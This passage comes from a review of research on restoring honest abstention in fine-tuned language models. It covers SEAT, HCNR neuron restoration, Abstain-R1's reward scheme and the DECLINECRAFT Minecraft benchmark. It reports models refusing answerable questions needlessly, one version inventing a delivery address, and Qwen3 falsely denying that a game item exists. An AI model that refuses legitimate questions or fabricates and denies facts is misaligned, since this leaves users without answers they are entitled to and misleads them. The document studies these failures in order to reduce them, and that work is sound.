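Shen and colleagues also removed each part of SEAT in turn, using Llama and the invented contracts. Abstention was 63% with the altered examples but all weights trainable, 81% with 80% of the weights frozen but no altered examples, and 95% with both. They trained the versions with frozen weights at twice the learning rate, so a lower learning rate doesn't explain why freezing helped.

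The choice of weights to freeze mattered only without the altered examples. Freezing the smallest weights gave 86%, and freezing those most important for abstention gave 91%, compared with 81% for a random choice. The 91% is inflated because Shen and colleagues estimated importance on the same questions they used for the test. With the altered examples, all three choices gave 94% or 95%.

The altered examples matter more for questions close to the training data than the averages suggest. Asked for the delivery address in a contract it hadn't seen, the version that only froze weights made up "34, Rue Pasteur, Brussels, Belgium", while SEAT's version replied that it had no information about such a contract. Shen and colleagues also tested models tuned on contracts with questions about the invented authors, and vice versa. SEAT still abstained on 91% to 96% of these questions.

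SEAT's high abstention did not come from refusing every question, which was also a concern with rehearsal. On well-known factual questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, its models recalled the correct answer 99.1% of the time on average. Those questions are very easy and look nothing like the invented ones, but other tests also suggest that the models still answer what they know. After SEAT tuning, Llama's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.6% on TriviaQA, stayed at 64% on MMLU, and fell from 76.3% to 74.3% on grade-school maths.

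### Doubts about SEAT

The human judges may have been a little generous. They accepted as an abstention one reply to a question about who chooses the shipping method under an unseen contract, though it explained what "standard business practices" would be and called one of the invented companies the seller. Their written instructions were to reject vague hedging. Under phrase matching, which is also imperfect, SEAT's abstention rates were 84% to 98%. These were still well above every other method's rates in all but one comparison, where SEAT led replay by only 4 points.

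Shen and colleagues generated the replacement names with the procedures used to build the contract and author datasets, so the model might have learned to decline questions containing that type of random name. However, the contracts it memorised contain the same type of name, and the version trained with SEAT also declined the question about Kevin Farrell, a real person.

SEAT's penalty preserves the starting model's mistakes, such as inventing an answer about an unknown company or abstaining needlessly. The method also needs an identifiable subject to replace. This is easy to find in a contract or an order, and possible to find in a question about a named drug, but harder in an exam question that asks for a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. Shen and colleagues did not test SEAT on medical or legal questions, so its excellent results apply mainly to memorising records.

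### How HCNR repairs a finished model

Shi and colleagues designed HCNR (honesty-critical neurons restoration) for developers who discover the loss of abstention only after training. They used this method in their weight-resetting experiment, with 128 examples of abstention and 128 examples of the domain task. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix, which computes one number in a layer's output.

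First, the program estimates how important each neuron is for abstention and for the task. It runs each set of examples through the model and averages the squared gradients of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights. A large value means that small changes to the neuron would affect the loss a lot. The two importance scores, $s_{\text{hon}}$ and $s_{\text{task}}$, combine into a priority:

$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \log \frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}.$$

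A neuron with scores of 4 for abstention and 1 for the task has a priority of 5.5. If both scores are 4, the priority is zero, because restoring that neuron could harm the task as much as it helps abstention. The program marks the top half of the neurons in each matrix as candidates.

Next, the program measures how far tuning moved the candidate neurons relative to their original size, and selects the 40% of matrices where they moved furthest. It then resets the candidates in those matrices, which are half of the neurons there and 20% of the total, to their values in the starting model.

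The last step is compensation. The restored neurons now work beside neurons that fine-tuning has changed, so the layer's output on abstention examples still differs from the original. If $X$ holds the inputs to a layer on those examples, HCNR adjusts the restored weights to reduce

$$\|W_{\text{repaired}} X - W_{\text{start}} X\|^2.$$

A formula borrowed from research on pruning networks gives the adjustment directly, so no further training is necessary.

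The derivation of the importance scores is weak because it assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights randomly, by similar amounts in every direction. Gradients from a thousand similar examples push the weights in consistent directions. The scores are better understood as a rule of thumb, which is supported by the experiments with randomly chosen neurons and by a test that ignored the task scores. After HotpotQA tuning, ignoring those scores lowered task accuracy from 30.3% to 28.3% and the refusal gap from 43 points to 33.

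### HCNR against retraining

Shi and colleagues compared HCNR with prompting, rehearsal and three kinds of retraining. The retraining methods were RAIT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) after a short round of supervised training on abstentions, and ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in a single step.

The table gives the average gap over five test sets. It also gives average abstention rates over the four evenly split sets, calculated from F1 and the gap, first for unanswerable questions and then for answerable ones.

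| Repair | Gap, HotpotQA | Abstention, HotpotQA | Task accuracy, HotpotQA | Gap, MedMCQA | Abstention, MedMCQA | Task accuracy, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 37% / 11% | 30.7% | 34.6 | 44% / 12% | 10.3% |
| Examples in the prompt | 14.3 | 13% / 1% | 30.7% | 29.9 | 34% / 6% | 10.3% |
| Rehearsal | 5.7 | 98% / 93% | 29.2% | 8.1 | 98% / 90% | 10.4% |
| RAIT | 33.4 | 91% / 62% | 27.1% | 23.7 | 91% / 68% | 9.6% |
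| DPO | 37.4 | 89% / 55% | 29.0% | 29.6 | 85% / 56% | 9.5% |
| ORPO | 39.9 | 79% / 41% | 29.6% | 44.0 | 70% / 29% | 10.1% |
| HCNR | 42.6 | 85% / 47% | 30.3% | 46.2 | 79% / 36% | 10.3% |

HCNR had the widest gap on both datasets and lost almost no task accuracy. Its lead over ORPO was only 2 to 3 points, and on FalseQA its gap was narrower than with no repair. Its advantage in data was much clearer, since it used 256 examples and the three kinds of retraining used between 3,000 and 9,000. HCNR also took about 4 minutes on one GPU, while RAIT took 9, ORPO 17 to 31 and DPO 24 to 43. Few developers would care about a difference of minutes at this scale, but thousands of suitable examples take work to produce.

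After HotpotQA tuning, HCNR raised abstention on answerable questions from 11% to 47%, a serious drawback that F1 doesn't show. Some of these refusals are reasonable, since "answerable" means only that an answer exists, and a model with 8 billion parameters won't know every answer. But the test sets don't record whether the model would have been right. Stable task accuracy gives little reassurance, because it covers only questions that resemble the tuning data.

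Worked examples in the prompt made the fine-tuned models abstain less. Shi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had weakened the models' ability to learn from a prompt. If so, instructions that make a chat model cautious may stop working once a company has fine-tuned it.

### What HCNR's 33.25% measures

The abstract, in the published version as well, claims that HCNR "effectively recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty". Shi and colleagues seem to be describing a share of the loss. That share would be

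$$\frac{\text{score after repair} - \text{score after tuning}}{\text{score before tuning} - \text{score after tuning}}.$$

Without scores from before tuning, readers can't calculate how much of the loss a method recovered. For example, HCNR widened the gap from 31.1 to 42.6 points after tuning on HotpotQA. That would be 40% of the loss if the starting model's gap was 60 points, but 83% if it was 45.

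The 33.25% figure looks more like a relative improvement over the tuned model. After HotpotQA tuning, HCNR raised average F1 from 52.0% to 72.8%, a relative gain of 40%. After MedMCQA tuning, it raised average F1 from 57.2% to 73.0%, a gain of 28%. The mean of those gains is about 34%, which is not an exact match, but the reported average may also include the two other datasets and several other models mentioned in the abstract. The figure isn't evidence that HCNR undoes a third of the damage.

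### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline faulty questions and explain what was missing. In one example, the problem is to find the value of $x^2 + y$, but $y$ is never defined. They began with supervised training on 4,600 examples with reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on a set of problems, about 30% of them unanswerable.

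On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1 point. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 point if it came with a correct explanation of what was missing. Any other reply to an unanswerable problem earned 0. Any well-formatted reply, to either kind of problem, earned 1 more point.

Suppose the model thinks there is a probability $q$ that a problem is unanswerable, and would solve it with probability $p$ otherwise. If abstaining on an unanswerable problem earns $c$, then abstaining has the higher expected reward when

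$$qc - (1 - q) > (1 - q)\,p.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and a correct explanation ($c = 1$), the model should abstain when $q$ is above 60%. Without the −1 penalty, the threshold would be 33%. The penalty therefore discourages needless abstention, as the results below from Liang and colleagues' own test confirm.

| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstains on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Refusal gap |
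|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −9 |
| Starting model, examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 36 |
| Supervised training only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 35 |
| Longer supervised training | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 54 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 4 |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 46 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 48 |

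The version without unanswerable questions is the most instructive for domain fine-tuning. It was the most accurate by 10 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it, but it almost never abstained. Liang and colleagues prefer the full version as the best compromise, although longer supervised training gave a wider refusal gap with lower accuracy.

The jump from 9% to 68% overstates the gain to expect on other datasets, because the test draws on the same source datasets as the supervised examples. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark the model had not trained on, abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 30% to 40%, while needless abstention rose from 15% to 17%.

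These rewards also teach a narrower skill than a domain model needs. If a problem has an answer that the model can't work out, a guess earns at least 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. The model learns to detect faulty questions and to guess at hard ones. Training a medical model this way would still favor guessing the dose of a real drug it had no information about.

### The cost in answers

Each of these research groups tested its own method. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) independently tested Abstain-R1 and two versions of Trust-Align, which its developers trained to refuse when documents don't support an answer. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and gave models passages from the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. That version contained the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 were about later additions, for example how many armour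 points copper horse armour provides.

All three abstention-tuned models answered "I don't know" more often than the models they were tuned from, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions and gave fewer correct answers. The drop in correct answers contradicts Liang and colleagues' finding that Abstain-R1 improves accuracy, though Thakur and colleagues had to change that model's prompt format, which may have affected its results.

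The smaller Trust-Align model abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its abstention rate was therefore about 33 points higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Qwen's gap can't have been more than 36 points, so the training may not have made the model any better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention tuning moved models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it.

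Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, achieved a better combination: it abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the others. It is about ten times as large as the smaller Trust-Align model, but size probably isn't the whole reason, because Thakur and colleagues found no significant relation between size and correct abstention among 20 open models.

They also counted false denials separately. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item in the game. The item exists, and the model had no basis for denying it. A legal model that denies that a new statute exists makes the same mistake, and a scoring rule that accepts any challenge to the question would count that mistake as a success.

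How much needless abstention a developer should accept depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. In most test sets, about half the questions are unanswerable, which favours cautious models. At the rates implied for HCNR after HotpotQA tuning, if 500 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the repaired model would correctly abstain on 240 more of them and refuse 180 more answerable ones. If only 50 were unanswerable, it would correctly abstain on 24 more and refuse 342 more answerable ones. A hospital might accept that if wrong answers are dangerous enough, but a customer-support service probably wouldn't.

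It may be better to give a model company records as documents when it answers than to make it memorise them. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, Thakur and colleagues found that supplying five relevant passages, without any training, raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17% to 56% and accuracy on answerable questions from 24% to 69%. Letting models request more passages lowered correct abstention to 46% and added less than one percentage point of accuracy. None of these models had gone through domain fine-tuning, so it remains untested whether documents would restore abstention in a model that had lost it.
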